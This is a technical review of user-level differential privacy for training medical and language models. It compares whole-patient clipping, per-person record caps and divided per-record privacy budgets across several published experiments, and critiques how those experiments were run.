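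Some of this computing time comes from the software. Record clipping needs a separate gradient for every record, while whole-patient clipping needs only one per patient, which a program can compute in a single pass over all of that patient's records. With 64 patients per step instead of 1,024 records, whole-patient clipping could in principle be faster. In practice this is difficult because GPUs work best on blocks of equal size, and patients have unequal numbers of records.

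Järv and colleagues say that software support for patient-level training in medicine is poor, and have published their own PyTorch code. Other frameworks offer more support. For example, the documentation for JAX-Privacy's *jax_privacy.clipping.clipped_grad* has a worked example of per-user clipping. The function takes users in blocks with the same number of records each, so a hospital would have to pad the shorter histories and make its loss function ignore the padding.

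### Weak points in the comparison

On the heart tracings, the intervals for whole-patient clipping and for one record per patient overlap almost completely, so neither method was clearly better. On the skin images, whole-patient clipping clearly did better than one image per patient, but its interval overlaps with that of the cap of three. These intervals also leave out the error from the small test set. With 117 melanomas and 483 other images, the standard error of an AUC near 0.70 is about 0.03. Part of that error cancels when comparing models, because all of them were tested on the same 600 images, but a lead of 0.03 could easily disappear on a different test set.

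With the same number of passes over the data, the skin model with one image per patient took about 60 steps and the whole-patient model about 970, so some of the gap may come from too little training. Järv and colleagues considered two alternatives. Using the same sampling rate for every method made the batches very small when there was little data, and the training loss was higher. Processing the same total number of records, as Charles and colleagues did, required many more steps for the smallest training set, and the added noise made it hard to keep training stable.

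The shared clipping norm, C = 10, may have favoured whole-patient clipping. The noise is proportional to C, and a sum of 16 gradients is usually longer than a single gradient. If most single-image gradients were much shorter than 10, a smaller C would have reduced the noise in the capped and one-image runs with little extra clipping, and the gap might have narrowed.

Järv and colleagues chose the learning rates and other settings by repeated runs on the private data and left those runs out of the privacy budget, a practice they warn against in real applications. The true ε is therefore somewhat above 10, and they assume that the excess is about equal for all methods. The settings also differed between methods. The heart models with a cap of three kept diverging, so their learning rate was 0.1 instead of 0.25.

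Even ε = 10 is a loose guarantee, but a stricter one may not have been feasible on the heart tracings. The models trained on one tracing per patient, or on at most three, worked best at learning rates just below the point where training broke down. Järv and colleagues take this as a sign that ε = 10 may be close to the strictest workable guarantee.

The models were also small, and the heart network had one-sixteenth as many channels as the design it was based on. The best melanoma model scored 0.70, while the winner of the 2017 competition that used the same 600 test images scored 0.87. Without a non-private version of the same melanoma model, we can't tell how much of that difference is due to private training. Järv and colleagues call these early results and plan to add larger datasets. They measured only accuracy, so we don't know whether whole-patient clipping prevents the memorisation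 bias that keeping one record per patient almost eliminated.

### An earlier method for kidney tissue

Järv and colleagues know of only one other experimental paper on this kind of protection outside federated learning, the 2024 study of language models by Chua and colleagues. In an older medical example, *P3SGD* (2019), Wu, Zhao and colleagues trained networks to recognise glomeruli, the kidney's filtering units, using about 50 images from each of 1,216 patients.

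The program picks each patient with probability 0.1, trains a temporary copy of the model on all of that patient's images, and takes the change in the weights as the patient's contribution. It clips this change once, so the two-line proof applies too. It then averages the changes and adds noise at two levels. Finally, it chooses at random which version to keep, favouring the one with the lower error, and this choice uses some of the privacy budget.

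One network, trained on 1,000 patients and tested on 216, reached 95.23% accuracy with private training at ε = 6.97, compared with 92.25% with ordinary training. Private training rarely beats ordinary training, but here the ordinary model overfitted, scoring 99.85% on its own training images, while noise and clipping kept the private model from memorising them. DropBlock, which randomly blanks out parts of the network during training, achieved most of the same gain without privacy, reaching 94.87%.

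The ε of 6.97 is also a weaker guarantee than it looks next to the ε of 10 in the 2026 experiments. Wu and colleagues set δ to about 0.0005, which is only half of one divided by the number of training patients and 5,000 times the δ that Järv and colleagues used. At that smaller δ, their ε would be higher. Wu and colleagues did choose some of their settings more safely, using the public dataset on which they pre-trained the network.

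Wu and colleagues also tried to reconstruct training images from the models' internal features. In their examples, tissue outlines are visible in reconstructions from the ordinary model and missing in those from the private one. But the average image similarity score was 27.84 for the ordinary model and 27.82 for the private one, which does not support their claim that the private model resists the attack better.

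## How many records to keep per person: emails and book summaries

In the experiments by Järv and colleagues, a cap of three records per patient gave the worst model for heart tracings but a better model for skin images than a cap of one or seven. Researchers who fine-tune language models have studied the choice of cap in more detail, using text from people who each wrote between one and several thousand emails.

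### What a higher cap costs

A low cap discards records and misrepresents the people who had many of them. If a hospital keeps two admissions per patient, someone with heart failure and fifteen admissions counts for no more than someone with two. *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* (2024) points out that the data a cap removes may be the most anomalous or interesting. A high cap keeps those records, but training then needs enough noise to hide that many records from one person, which degrades what the model learns from everyone.

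The increase in noise depends on how many people reach the cap. In the calculation for k records, ε depended mostly on kq, where q is the sampling rate. If M_k records remain after capping and the batch size is B, then q = B/M_k. So for a fixed batch size and number of steps, the noise multiplier grows roughly in proportion to k/M_k.

The ratio stays at 1/N if all N people have at least k records, and grows almost k-fold if hardly anyone has more than one. Most patients in PTB-XL, a set of heart tracings, have only one, and by this ratio a cap of three should need about 2.6 times as much noise as a cap of one. Järv and colleagues needed 2.5 times as much.

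### The best cap for a simple total

Amin, Kulesza and colleagues (2019), in *Bounding User Contributions*, analysed this trade-off, starting with a problem much simpler than training a model. Suppose a hospital wants to publish its total number of admissions. It counts at most T admissions for each patient and adds random noise with an average size of T/ε. If patient i has x_i admissions, the expected error is at most

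T/ε + Σ max(0, x_i − T).

The first term is the noise and the second is the number of admissions that the cap leaves out. Raising T by one adds 1/ε to the noise and recovers one admission from every patient above the cap. This helps as long as more than 1/ε patients are above the cap, so the best cap is the ⌈1/ε⌉-th largest count. At ε = 0.1 the best cap is the tenth largest count, no matter how far the top nine patients exceed it.

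Amin and colleagues tested the rule on 20 million film ratings from 138,000 people. They compared it with capping each person's ratings at the median number per person or at the 95th percentile. Each fixed percentile was close to the best choice for at most one value of ε. At other values it either discarded too many ratings or required too much noise.

They then extended the analysis to model training and bounded the extra error by the sum of the bias from capping, the ordinary error from limited data, and the privacy noise. The bias depends on how many records the cap removes and how much people differ, and it is zero if everyone's records come from the same distribution. The bound shows the direction of each effect but is too loose for choosing a cap. For a cap that keeps 90% of the records, it allows a bias of up to 0.63 on a loss scale from 0 to 1.

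Amin and colleagues also argue that no cap on records per person removes both bias and noise, however much data there is. Their argument applies when individuals hold a fixed share of a growing dataset, such as when a few very active users always write 5% of all posts. A hospital has less of this problem, because one patient's share shrinks as the hospital adds patients.

The rule for totals does not carry over to training. At ε = 1, it would set the cap for the Enron emails described below at the largest count, 5,049 emails from one sender. By the k/M_k estimate, training with that cap would need about 380 times as much noise as training on one email per sender, and would use 13 times as many emails. A total needs only one random number added as noise, and the heavy contributors add a lot to the total. Training adds noise to every weight it adjusts, often hundreds of thousands or more.

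*Smoothly Bounding User Contributions in Differential Privacy* (Epasto, Mahdian and colleagues, 2020) puts weights on records as an alternative to a hard cap, which discards those above a threshold. For averages, *Bounding User Contributions for User-Level Differentially Private Mean Estimation* (2025) derives the strategy with the lowest worst-case error. On independent samples, that strategy clearly outperformed an earlier well-known one. Charles and colleagues think it is unclear how to adapt weighting methods to large language models, because those methods choose the weights from a formula for the final accuracy, and no such formula exists for these models.

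### Emails and book summaries

Chua and colleagues ran one of the first systematic tests on language models in 2024. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, which has about 125 million parameters, on two datasets. They used LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains small added matrices, so that fewer weights would need noise.

| | Enron emails | BookSum summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy unit | One sender | One book |
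| Training records | 240,173 | 9,600 |
| Units (approximate) | 18,200 | 184 |
| Average records per unit | 13.2 | 52.2 |
| Median | 2 | 28.5 |
| Maximum | 5,049 | 266 |

The Enron emails resemble a hospital's records more closely than BookSum does, because most people in the Enron data have few records and a handful have thousands. BookSum has no author names, so the privacy guarantee in that experiment covers books instead of people.

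Because at least half of the Enron senders have no more than two emails, a cap of ten emails per sender must discard at least 55% of the emails, a cap of five at least 73% and a cap of two at least 85%.

The emails are also less varied than their number suggests, because Chua and colleagues made a separate record for each recipient of an email, all with the same text. Some of the heaviest senders may have high counts largely because of these copies.

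They measured the models by perplexity on unseen text. A perplexity of 30 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it had to choose among 30 equally likely pieces, so lower is better. This table shows the results for the emails when each sender contributes k randomly chosen records:

| | k = 2 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 | 35.67 | **34.26** | 35.23 |
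| ε = 3 | 32.01 | **30.92** | 31.45 |
| ε = 8 | 30.13 | 28.74 | **28.51** |
| No privacy | 23.00 | 19.88 | **19.53** |

Five emails per sender worked best under the stricter guarantees and ten under the loosest. The trade-off predicts this, since a looser guarantee requires less noise and so leaves room for the noise that a higher cap adds. The choice of cap, k, affects perplexity less than the privacy guarantee does. At a given ε, the best k lowers perplexity by 1.1 to 1.6 compared with the worst, while removing privacy protection altogether lowers it by 9 or more.

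The comparison is weaker because, when a sender had fewer than k emails, the program repeated some of them until there were k, which an ordinary cap would not do. With k = 10, at least half of the senders therefore appear as one or two emails repeated five or more times. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that the repetition may have made the models worse. Any such effect would have been greatest at high k.

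On the book summaries, the cap on records per person, k, hardly mattered. At ε = 1, perplexity was between 27.3 and 27.6 for every k from 2 to 50. The one outlier was k = 50 at ε = 3, where perplexity was 29.68, worse than the 27.49 for the same k at ε = 1. The stricter ε = 1 requires more noise, which should not produce a better model, so the ε = 3 run probably went wrong.

### Which records to keep

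With k fixed at ten, Chua and colleagues compared five ways of choosing each person's records. Two of them use a record's perplexity under the original GPT-2, which measures how poorly a model not trained on the private data predicts the text. All five depend only on that person's records, so they don't weaken the privacy guarantee.

| Emails kept | Longest | Random | Most surprising | Least surprising | Shortest |
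|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 | **34.95** | 35.23 | 35.28 | 35.28 | 35.24 |
| ε = 3 | **31.32** | 31.45 | 31.53 | 31.62 | 31.94 |
| ε = 8 | **28.23** | 28.51 | 28.40 | 28.58 | 28.70 |

Keeping the longest emails was best at every ε, but it beat a random choice by only 0.1 to 0.3, much less than the effect of k. Chua and colleagues suggest that long emails are more informative. On the book summaries, the five rules were within 0.1 of one another and none was consistently best.

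They suggest that the choice matters more for emails because emails vary more in length and content. Their statistics support this for content but not for length. The most surprising emails were far more surprising than the rest, but the longest emails were only about 24% longer on average than the shortest, while the longest book summaries were 2.4 times as long as the shortest. The median sender has two emails, so with k = 10 there is no choice to make for at least half of the senders, and the rules differ only for the rest.

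These results suggest that choosing at random which of a patient's records to keep is a reasonable default for a hospital. Keeping the longest clinical notes might help slightly, although long notes may come from the sickest patients' worst admissions. The test did not include keeping the most recent records, the rule Knolle and colleagues used for their heart tracings.

Choosing records is harder when one record, such as an email thread or a note about a mother and her newborn, belongs to several people, because keeping it counts toward each person's cap. *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy* (2025) treats each record as a link between its owners and looks for the largest set of records in which nobody exceeds their cap. The cap can differ from person to person.

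### Comparison with whole-person clipping

Chua and colleagues also tried whole-patient clipping with email senders in place of patients, called whole-person clipping here. In this method, k is the number of records that the program draws from each sampled person in one step, not a cap on each person's records in the training set. The program can draw different records the next time it samples that person. A higher k takes more computing time but needs no extra noise, because the program clips once per person.

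The records don't have to be fixed in advance, so the program can also ignore the boundaries between them. The best rule joined all of a person's texts and cut out a random stretch at each step. For heart data, a rough equivalent would be to cut a random ten-second window from all of a patient's recordings.

With each method at its best settings, the perplexities were nearly the same:

| | Emails, capped | Emails, whole-person | Books, capped | Books, whole-person |
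|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.5 | 35.28 | 35.08 | 27.50 | 27.43 |
| ε = 1 | 33.50 | 33.36 | 27.41 | 27.29 |
| ε = 3 | 31.01 | 30.98 | 27.17 | 27.15 |
| ε = 8 | 28.51 | 28.32 | 27.00 | 27.02 |

Chua and colleagues conclude that whole-person clipping is better, especially under strict guarantees. The evidence is thin. The largest gap is 0.2, and they don't report the variation between repeated runs. Two of the capped method's results in their own earlier tests would have beaten whole-person clipping: a cap of ten with the longest emails scored 28.23 at ε = 8, and a cap of five with random emails scored 30.92 at ε = 3. They also write that whole-person clipping improves steadily with k, but on the emails k = 5 was worse than k = 2 at all three values of ε.

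The capped method was more sensitive to the choice of clipping norm on the book summaries, which matters because each extra tuning run on private data uses some of the privacy budget. With either method, each step took 4% to 9% longer than ordinary training, a much smaller slowdown than in the medical experiments, probably because LoRA trains so few weights.

### A larger test with a fixed computing budget

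Charles and colleagues studied the same two methods independently at about the same time, with a model of 350 million parameters and far more data. They pre-trained the model on web text after removing near-copies of the private data, then fine-tuned it on two collections:

| | Stack Overflow | CC-News |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy unit | One user | One news website |
| Training records | 135.8 million | 661,600 |
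| Units | 342,500 | 7,400 |
| Median records per unit | 183 | 16 |
| Maximum | 194,200 | 24,400 |

Both methods processed the same number of records per step, so neither could win simply by computing more.

For the capped method, the best k was about 128 on Stack Overflow and 16 on CC-News, each close to the median number of records per person. This held across computing budgets and for ε from 1 to 64. Charles and colleagues therefore recommend setting the cap at the median, which a hospital could estimate privately.

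By the k/M_k estimate, the median is a safe cap. At least half of the people have enough records to fill it, so M_k is at least kN/2. The noise multiplier is then at most about twice what it would be with one record per person, if the batch size and number of steps stay the same. This limit does not hold for caps above the median.

The median is a safe cap, but the other experiments give mixed support for it as the best one. In PTB-XL, the median is one tracing per patient, and a cap of one did much better than a cap of three. In the Enron emails, the median is two, and a cap of two was the worst of the three tested at every ε. Amin and colleagues had already warned against a fixed percentile, because the best cap for a total rises with ε. The median still seems to be a good starting point when a hospital cannot do several private training runs.

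With whole-person clipping, the computing budget is split between people per step and records per person. On Stack Overflow at ε = 4, the best approach was to keep one record per person until each step had 512 people, and only then to add records. The best number of records per person was always at least ten times smaller than the number of people. Earlier federated learning experiments had used 1,000 people with 256 records each. With about the same computing, 4,096 people with 64 records each gave a lower loss.

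Charles and colleagues turned this into a procedure for finding good settings without training many models:

1. Start with one record per person and 32 people per step.
2. Estimate how much the noise would fall if the number of people doubled, using the accounting program.
3. Estimate how much it would fall if the number of records doubled. Averaging more records shortens a person's gradient, so the program can use a smaller clipping norm.
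4. Double whichever gives the larger reduction, and repeat until the computing budget runs out.

Step 3 uses gradients from real people, so a hospital would have to run it on public data or spend some privacy budget on it.

On Stack Overflow, whole-person clipping did at least as well as the capped method in every setting, with the largest advantage at small ε and large computing budgets. The CC-News results are less clear. The 2024 paper reports that whole-person clipping did better there, especially when ε was small or the computing budget large. But in their 2025 summary of the same research, Ganesh and Charles list strong privacy (small ε) as one of the cases where it was not the better method on CC-News. In both accounts, whole-person clipping needs a large computing budget.

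The ε values in these experiments are suitable for comparing methods but are not real privacy guarantees. Both teams shuffled their data but calculated ε as if they had sampled it independently. For CC-News, Charles and colleagues also calculated the noise as if the dataset had ten times as many websites as it did.

### When more records per person should help

Theoretical results are more favorable for people with many records. Suppose a person's m records are independent draws from the same distribution as everyone else's. The average of those records has a standard deviation √m times smaller than that of a single record. Different people's averages are therefore close together, so replacing one person's average with another's changes the result very little, and less noise is needed to hide the change.

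Levy, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with User-Level Privacy*, built algorithms on this idea. For estimating an average, the algorithm first finds, privately, a small region that contains almost everyone's average. It then moves any outlying average into that region and adds noise in proportion to the size of the region. For several learning problems, the error due to privacy is roughly proportional to

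1/(n ε √m),

where n is the number of people. Doubling the number of patients halves this error, but halving it by collecting more records requires four times as many per patient. Levy and colleagues accordingly recommend recruiting more people over collecting more from each one. They also prove that with a fixed number of people the error never reaches zero, even if each of them supplies unlimited records.

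The algorithms need different people's records to come from similar distributions. If each person's distribution is arbitrary, extra records from the same people do not help.

In *User-Level Differential Privacy With Few Examples Per User*, Ghazi, Manurangsi and colleagues (2023) extended the saving to people with only a few records, which is the usual case in a hospital. They showed how to convert any record-level method into one that protects whole people. With m records per person, the part of the required number of people that is due to privacy falls by a factor of about √m. If each patient had nine independent records, that part would be about a third as large.

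Group privacy allows the privacy loss for m records to be m times the loss for one record. If an attacker compares two sets of m records drawn independently from the same distribution, the loss is usually only about √m times the loss for one record, but a guarantee also has to cover unusual datasets. The algorithm of Ghazi and colleagues therefore first tests, privately, whether the data is close to a dataset where the smaller loss would not hold, and returns no result if it is. This test is too computationally inefficient to run on a large neural network.

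### Ten similar records can be worth fewer than two

A patient's records are rarely independent, because the same body and the same chronic illness produced them. Suppose any two records from the same patient have correlation ρ, and each has variance s². The variance of the average of m records is then

s² · (1 + (m − 1)ρ) / m.

The average of m independent records has variance s²/m. The correlated records are therefore worth

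m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones, which statisticians call the effective number of records. Ten records with ρ = 0.5 are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8.

| Records | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1.09 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.10 |
| 50 | 50 | 8.5 | 2.0 | 1.11 |
| No limit | no limit | 10 | 2 | 1.11 |

If one patient's records have correlation ρ, their effective number is at most 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand tracings from one patient count as no more than two independent ones.

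The same formula applies to gradients, with the cosine similarity between a patient's gradients in place of the correlation. If each gradient has length C, their average has length C divided by the square root of the effective number. If a patient has ten gradients at right angles to each other, a hospital using whole-patient clipping can lower the clipping norm from C to 0.32C, which cuts the noise by 68%. If the cosine similarity is 0.5, the hospital can lower the norm only to 0.74C, which cuts the noise by 26%.

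Charles and colleagues simulated 256 people with 16 records each. The differences between people were as large as the differences between one person's records, so the correlation between two records from the same person was exactly 0.5, and one person's 16 records gave about as much information as 1.9 independent records. In these simulations, using more records per person in each training step helped most when one person's records varied widely, the computing budget was large or ε was small.

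They also examined the opposite extreme, in which all of a person's gradients are identical. They conjecture that in this case the capped method, if it keeps everyone's records, never needs more noise than whole-person clipping, and they prove a weaker form of this. Sampling by record usually draws a few of a person's records at a time, and their influence is easier to hide than that of all the person's records at once. A hospital with many near-identical scans per patient might therefore do better with the capped method, even though whole-person clipping did better in most of the tests on text.

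### Why the theoretical gains did not appear

Chua and colleagues tested whether real text meets the assumptions behind the theory. They chose a 2024 algorithm by Asi and Liu, which has the best known error rate for its class of problems if all records are independent draws from one distribution. At each step, the algorithm averages each person's gradients and checks how many of these averages lie within a distance τ of one another. If most do, it removes the outliers and adds noise proportional to τ rather than to the clipping norm C. Otherwise, it stops.

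For most settings, the algorithm adds less noise than ordinary whole-person clipping only if τ is below about a tenth of C, because checking the distances uses part of the privacy budget and the noise formula includes large constant factors. On both the emails and the book summaries, τ was about equal to C, meaning that two people's average gradients were about as far apart as the clipping norm. The algorithm would therefore almost never have reached the step that saves noise. Chua and colleagues conclude that the independence assumption is too restrictive for practical use and ask theorists for more realistic alternatives.

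In the experiments, each person supplied at most 50 records per step, and the median Enron sender had two. Drawing more records would probably not have closed the gap. More records make each person's average less random, but two people who write about different things will have different averages however many emails they send. The averages of patients with different diseases would probably also differ.

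### Larger models

GPT-2 dates from 2019, and both studies used models that are small by current standards. Chua and colleagues repeated part of their test on GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large, which has about 774 million parameters. For the capped method at ε = 1, the largest model had a perplexity of 19.28 with k = 2 or 5, 19.32 with k = 10 and 20.04 with k = 50. As with the small model, low caps worked better at small ε. Using the larger model lowered perplexity by about 8, far more than any choice of k did.

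Some later experiments fine-tune larger models but protect single texts rather than people, so they don't need a cap on records per person. *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping* (Ullah, Aketi and colleagues, 2026) reduces the memory needed to clip each record's gradient and tests the method on Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion parameters. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) sets δ from the number of text sequences, not the number of people.

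That paper also cites a reason to use smaller models in private training. With a training budget of 10²² arithmetic operations, the best model size is about 100 million parameters with privacy and 10 billion without. GPT-2 small is therefore about the right size for a model trained privately from scratch on that budget. These sizes don't directly apply to a hospital that fine-tunes an existing model, because most of that model's training used public data.

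Other recent work does protect whole people. *DP-LAC* (2026) fine-tunes language models by federated learning and clips the complete update from each person's device instead of capping their records. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) uses the Enron emails again, with whole-person clipping and a limit on emails per step. Senders with fewer emails than the limit contribute all they have, without repeating any as in the 2024 experiment. In that step, the private emails only determine how much weight to give each of several public datasets. The program then adds noise to a few mixture weights instead of thousands or millions of model weights, so it can tolerate a much noisier signal from each sender.

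## Dividing one privacy budget among a patient's X-rays

A uniform cap calibrates the noise to the patients who reach it, even when few do, as with the heart tracings that Järv and colleagues used. In *User-Level Differential Privacy in Medical Machine Learning*, Kaiser, Eigenmann and colleagues (2025) instead keep each patient's guarantee fixed and vary the protection of individual records.

Dividing one privacy budget among a patient's X-rays was tested on CheXpert, which contains 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. The number per patient varies from 1 to 92 because patients return for follow-up scans and a single visit can produce several views.

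### The same patient budget in unequal shares

Ignoring δ, suppose the hospital promises every patient ε = 8. With a uniform cap of eight images per patient, each image gets ε = 8/8 = 1, so a patient with only one image leaves seven-eighths of the budget unused. Kaiser and colleagues instead divide the 8 by the number of images each patient has.

| Patient's images | Uniform cap: ε per image | Uniform cap: ε for the patient | Divided budget: ε per image | Divided budget: ε for the patient |
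|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 8 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| 92 | 1 (84 images discarded) | 8 | 0.09 | 8 |

The hospital also has to divide δ. A total δ of 0.00001 per patient allows about 6 × 10⁻⁹ for each of eight images, by the exact group privacy series.

### Training with a different budget for each record

Ordinary DP-SGD gives every record the same ε. *Have it your way* (Boenisch, Mühl and colleagues, 2023) modifies DP-SGD so that each record can have its own ε, to respect people's differing wishes about privacy. It assumes that each person contributes one record. The definition of differential privacy changes only in that ε depends on which record the two neighbouring datasets differ by.

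Their sampling version uses records with small budgets less often. The program sets it up like this:

1. Choose the average batch size and the number of steps. The batch size divided by the number of records is the average sampling rate.
2. Find the noise multiplier that ordinary DP-SGD would need for the strictest budget in the data.
3. At that noise level, calculate the sampling rate at which each budget runs out exactly at the last step. Larger budgets allow higher rates.
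4. These rates average more than the intended rate, so lower the noise slightly and recalculate them. Repeat until the batches have the intended average size.

Their clipping version samples every record at the same rate but shortens the gradients of records with small budgets:

1. For each budget, find the noise multiplier σₚ that ordinary DP-SGD would need if every record had that budget.
2. Average these multipliers over all records, using the harmonic mean, to get one shared multiplier σ.
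3. Give each record the clipping norm C · σ/σₚ. The norms then average C.
4. Train as usual, adding noise with standard deviation σC to each batch.

The program adds noise of the same scale, σC, to every batch, but a record's protection depends on the ratio of that scale to the record's clipping norm, C · σ/σₚ. This ratio is σₚ, the noise multiplier the record's budget requires.

Boenisch and colleagues compared both versions with ordinary DP-SGD, which must give everyone the strictest budget in the data. On CIFAR-10, they assigned ε = 1 to 34% of the images, ε = 2 to 43% and ε = 3 to the rest. Accuracy was 57.9% with the sampling version and 58.0% with the clipping version, compared with 52.8% when every image had ε = 1. In a separate attack on models trained with the sampling version, images with the stricter budget of ε = 10 were harder to detect (AUC 0.54) than images with ε = 20 (0.58).

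### From personal preferences to image counts

Kaiser and colleagues use the same two programs, but they set each image's budget by how many images the patient has, not by anyone's preference. Under group privacy, the budgets of a patient's images then add up to the patient's total.

A small example shows what the programs do. Suppose a third of a hospital's images come from patients with one image, a third from patients with four and a third from patients with eight. The average sampling rate is 1% and the average clipping norm is C. When the noise is large, an image's privacy loss is roughly proportional to its sampling rate and to its clipping norm, which gives these settings:

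| Images per patient | ε per image | Sampling version: rate per image | Clipping version: norm per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2.18% | 2.18C |
| 4 | 2 | 0.55% | 0.55C |
| 8 | 1 | 0.27% | 0.27C |

With the sampling version, every patient has an average of 0.0218 images in a batch, however many they have in total. With the clipping version, the clipping norms for a patient's images always add up to 2.18C. Under a uniform cap of eight, a patient at the cap would have an average of 0.08 images in a batch, and hiding that patient's contribution would take about 3.7 times as much noise.

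The same reasoning gives a simple rule for the sampling version. If N patients share a batch of B images equally, each has B/N images in an average batch. A hospital that keeps one image per patient gets exactly the same figure. Dividing the budget should therefore need about the same noise as discarding all the repeats, while still letting the model learn from every image. For CheXpert, with the batch size of 64 that Kaiser and colleagues used, the figures would be:

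| Method | Images in an average batch that the noise must hide |
|---|---|
| Record-level protection | 0.0003 |
| One image per patient | 0.001 |
| Divided budget | 0.001 |
| Uniform cap of 64 | 0.018 |

These results are an estimate of the method's potential. Kaiser and colleagues set each image's budget with the general group privacy formula and Rényi accounting, which both overstate the privacy loss, so their models probably trained with more noise than necessary. They list the accounting among the things to improve. The mixture-of-Gaussians calculation should fit the method if its binomial weights use each patient's own number of images and sampling rate.

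### Results on CheXpert

The models had to detect five findings, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs. Kaiser and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, for 10,000 steps with a patient guarantee of ε = 8 and δ = 0.00001. They repeated the training with caps of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64 images per patient, and averaged five runs for each setting. They published the AUCs as curves, without a table of values, and the curves have this pattern:

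| Training method | AUC as the cap rises from 1 to 64 |
|---|---|
| No privacy | Highest (no cap) |
| Record-level protection | Lower than without privacy (no cap) |
| Uniform cap | Falls |
| Divided budget, sampling version | Roughly constant, close to record-level protection |
| Divided budget, clipping version | Roughly constant, close to record-level protection |

A higher cap gave the uniform method more images to learn from, but the extra noise outweighed that benefit. With a divided budget, the cap hardly mattered, as the B/N rule predicts. The two versions performed about equally well.

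The most encouraging result is that dividing the budget gave every patient ε = 8 at about the same AUC as record-level protection. If the record-level models had ε = 8 for each image, their guarantee weakened to ε = 32 for a patient with four images and to ε = 736 for the patient with 92.

Still, the flat curves also raise doubts about the method's practical value. At a cap of one, dividing the budget changes nothing, because each patient has one image with the full budget of 8. If the AUC stays about the same from there up to a cap of 64, the additional images helped very little, and a hospital could have discarded them and trained with standard software. The experiment shows that dividing the budget avoids the damage done by a high uniform cap, but not that it beats keeping one X-ray per patient.

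The length of training may be part of the reason. Training for 10,000 steps of 64 images draws 640,000 images, which is about ten passes over a set with one image per patient but fewer than three over the full dataset. CheXpert also has 65,240 patients, so even one image from each makes a fairly large training set. Discarding the repeats hurt results much more on the skin images that Järv and colleagues used, which came from far fewer patients, and a divided budget might show a clearer gain there. Kaiser and colleagues expect larger gains on more varied datasets and plan to test others. They have not yet compared their method with whole-patient clipping, which also uses every image.

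*Limits of Personalizing Differential Privacy Budgets* (Cyffers and Ziani, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect modest gains over a well-chosen cap. It studies the simpler task of estimating an average from people with different budgets, and compares two methods. The weighting method gives each person a weight suited to their budget. The threshold method picks a single threshold, discards everyone with a stricter budget and protects the rest at the threshold. With two levels of privacy, the threshold method's mean squared error is at most four times that of the best weighting, and in most cases the two are much closer. With many levels, the gap can grow without a fixed limit. Image counts from 1 to 92 produce many levels, so the theory allows for a larger gain, though its proofs cover averages, not neural networks.

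### The number of images as public information

Both versions calculate their settings from the complete list of image counts. Kaiser and colleagues therefore treat the number of images per patient as public, and consider this an acceptable risk in most cases. Other work on patient-level protection makes similar assumptions. For instance, *Bounding User Contributions for User-Level Differentially Private Mean Estimation* assumes everyone's record count is known.

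The number of X-rays a patient has can be sensitive, since someone with 92 chest X-rays has very probably been seriously ill. Boenisch and colleagues argue that individual budgets should stay private because they may be correlated with sensitive facts, and that only the party training the model needs to know them. But keeping the budgets secret does not restore the formal guarantee, because the standard proof assumes that the shared noise and everyone else's sampling rates are the same with and without the patient, and adding one patient with 92 images changes both.

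The hospital could probably avoid the problem by using public data or a private estimate to set the noise and each patient's total share in advance. One patient's count would then affect only how the program treats that patient's own images. The hospital would have to calculate ε for the worst possible count but would not need to assume that anyone's count is public.

Secret budgets cause a deeper problem if patients also have different totals, an extension that Kaiser and colleagues propose. Cyffers and Ziani prove this by taking two datasets that differ in one person's data and budget, and comparing each with a third in which that person has the strictest possible budget, ε*. Each comparison allows a privacy loss of at most ε*, so the loss between the two original datasets is at most 2ε*. Any method that keeps budgets secret in this strong sense must therefore give everyone nearly the strictest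 protection, and individual budgets gain almost nothing. When every patient has the same total of 8, the strictest budget is also 8, so the result adds no restriction.

*Hybrid-PDP* addresses the case where the records each person has are secret and both records and people have their own budgets. Its method privately picks a threshold, drops records with budgets below it and lowers all other record budgets to the threshold. It then keeps as many of each person's records as that person's total budget allows. With a threshold of 1 and a patient budget of 8, a patient keeps up to eight images. If all patients have the same budget, the method amounts to a uniform cap that the program chooses to suit the data. The experiments cover counts, sums and maximums, not model training.

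### Very uneven counts

Dividing the budget does not always remove the need for a cap on images per patient. The patient with 92 images has an ε of 0.09 for each, so the clipping version cuts each gradient to a small fraction of the usual length. Kaiser and colleagues warn that splitting a budget into so many pieces may reduce how much the model learns from the patient overall, and suggest a cutoff when some patients have, say, ten times as many records as others. On CheXpert, the AUC hardly changed for caps up to 64, so the splitting did no visible harm there. But few patients in the dataset have that many images, and the average AUC is a poor measure of how well the model works for them.

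### Removing patients who have used up their budget

A program can track how much of the privacy budget each patient has used instead of planning each image's share in advance. Feldman and Zrnic developed this approach in *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter* (2020). Koskela, Tobaben and Honkela tightened the accounting for Gaussian noise in *Individual Privacy Accounting with Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2022).

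A record's privacy loss in one step depends on the length of its gradient, which is often below the clipping norm. In a step that uses the whole dataset, a gradient of length g under noise with standard deviation s can shift the result by μ = g/s standard deviations. The program adds up each record's μ² over the steps. When the next step would take a record's sum above a fixed limit, the program drops that record and trains on the rest. This rule is called an individual privacy filter.

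Kaiser and colleagues considered a version that uses group privacy to track each patient's total privacy loss and removes all of a patient's images when the budget is gone. The number of images each patient has could then stay private. But patients with many images would use up their budgets first, and models tend to get worse on data they no longer train on, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Stopping training as soon as patients begin to drop out would avoid this but leave most of the other patients' budgets unused. Kaiser and colleagues did not pursue the idea further.

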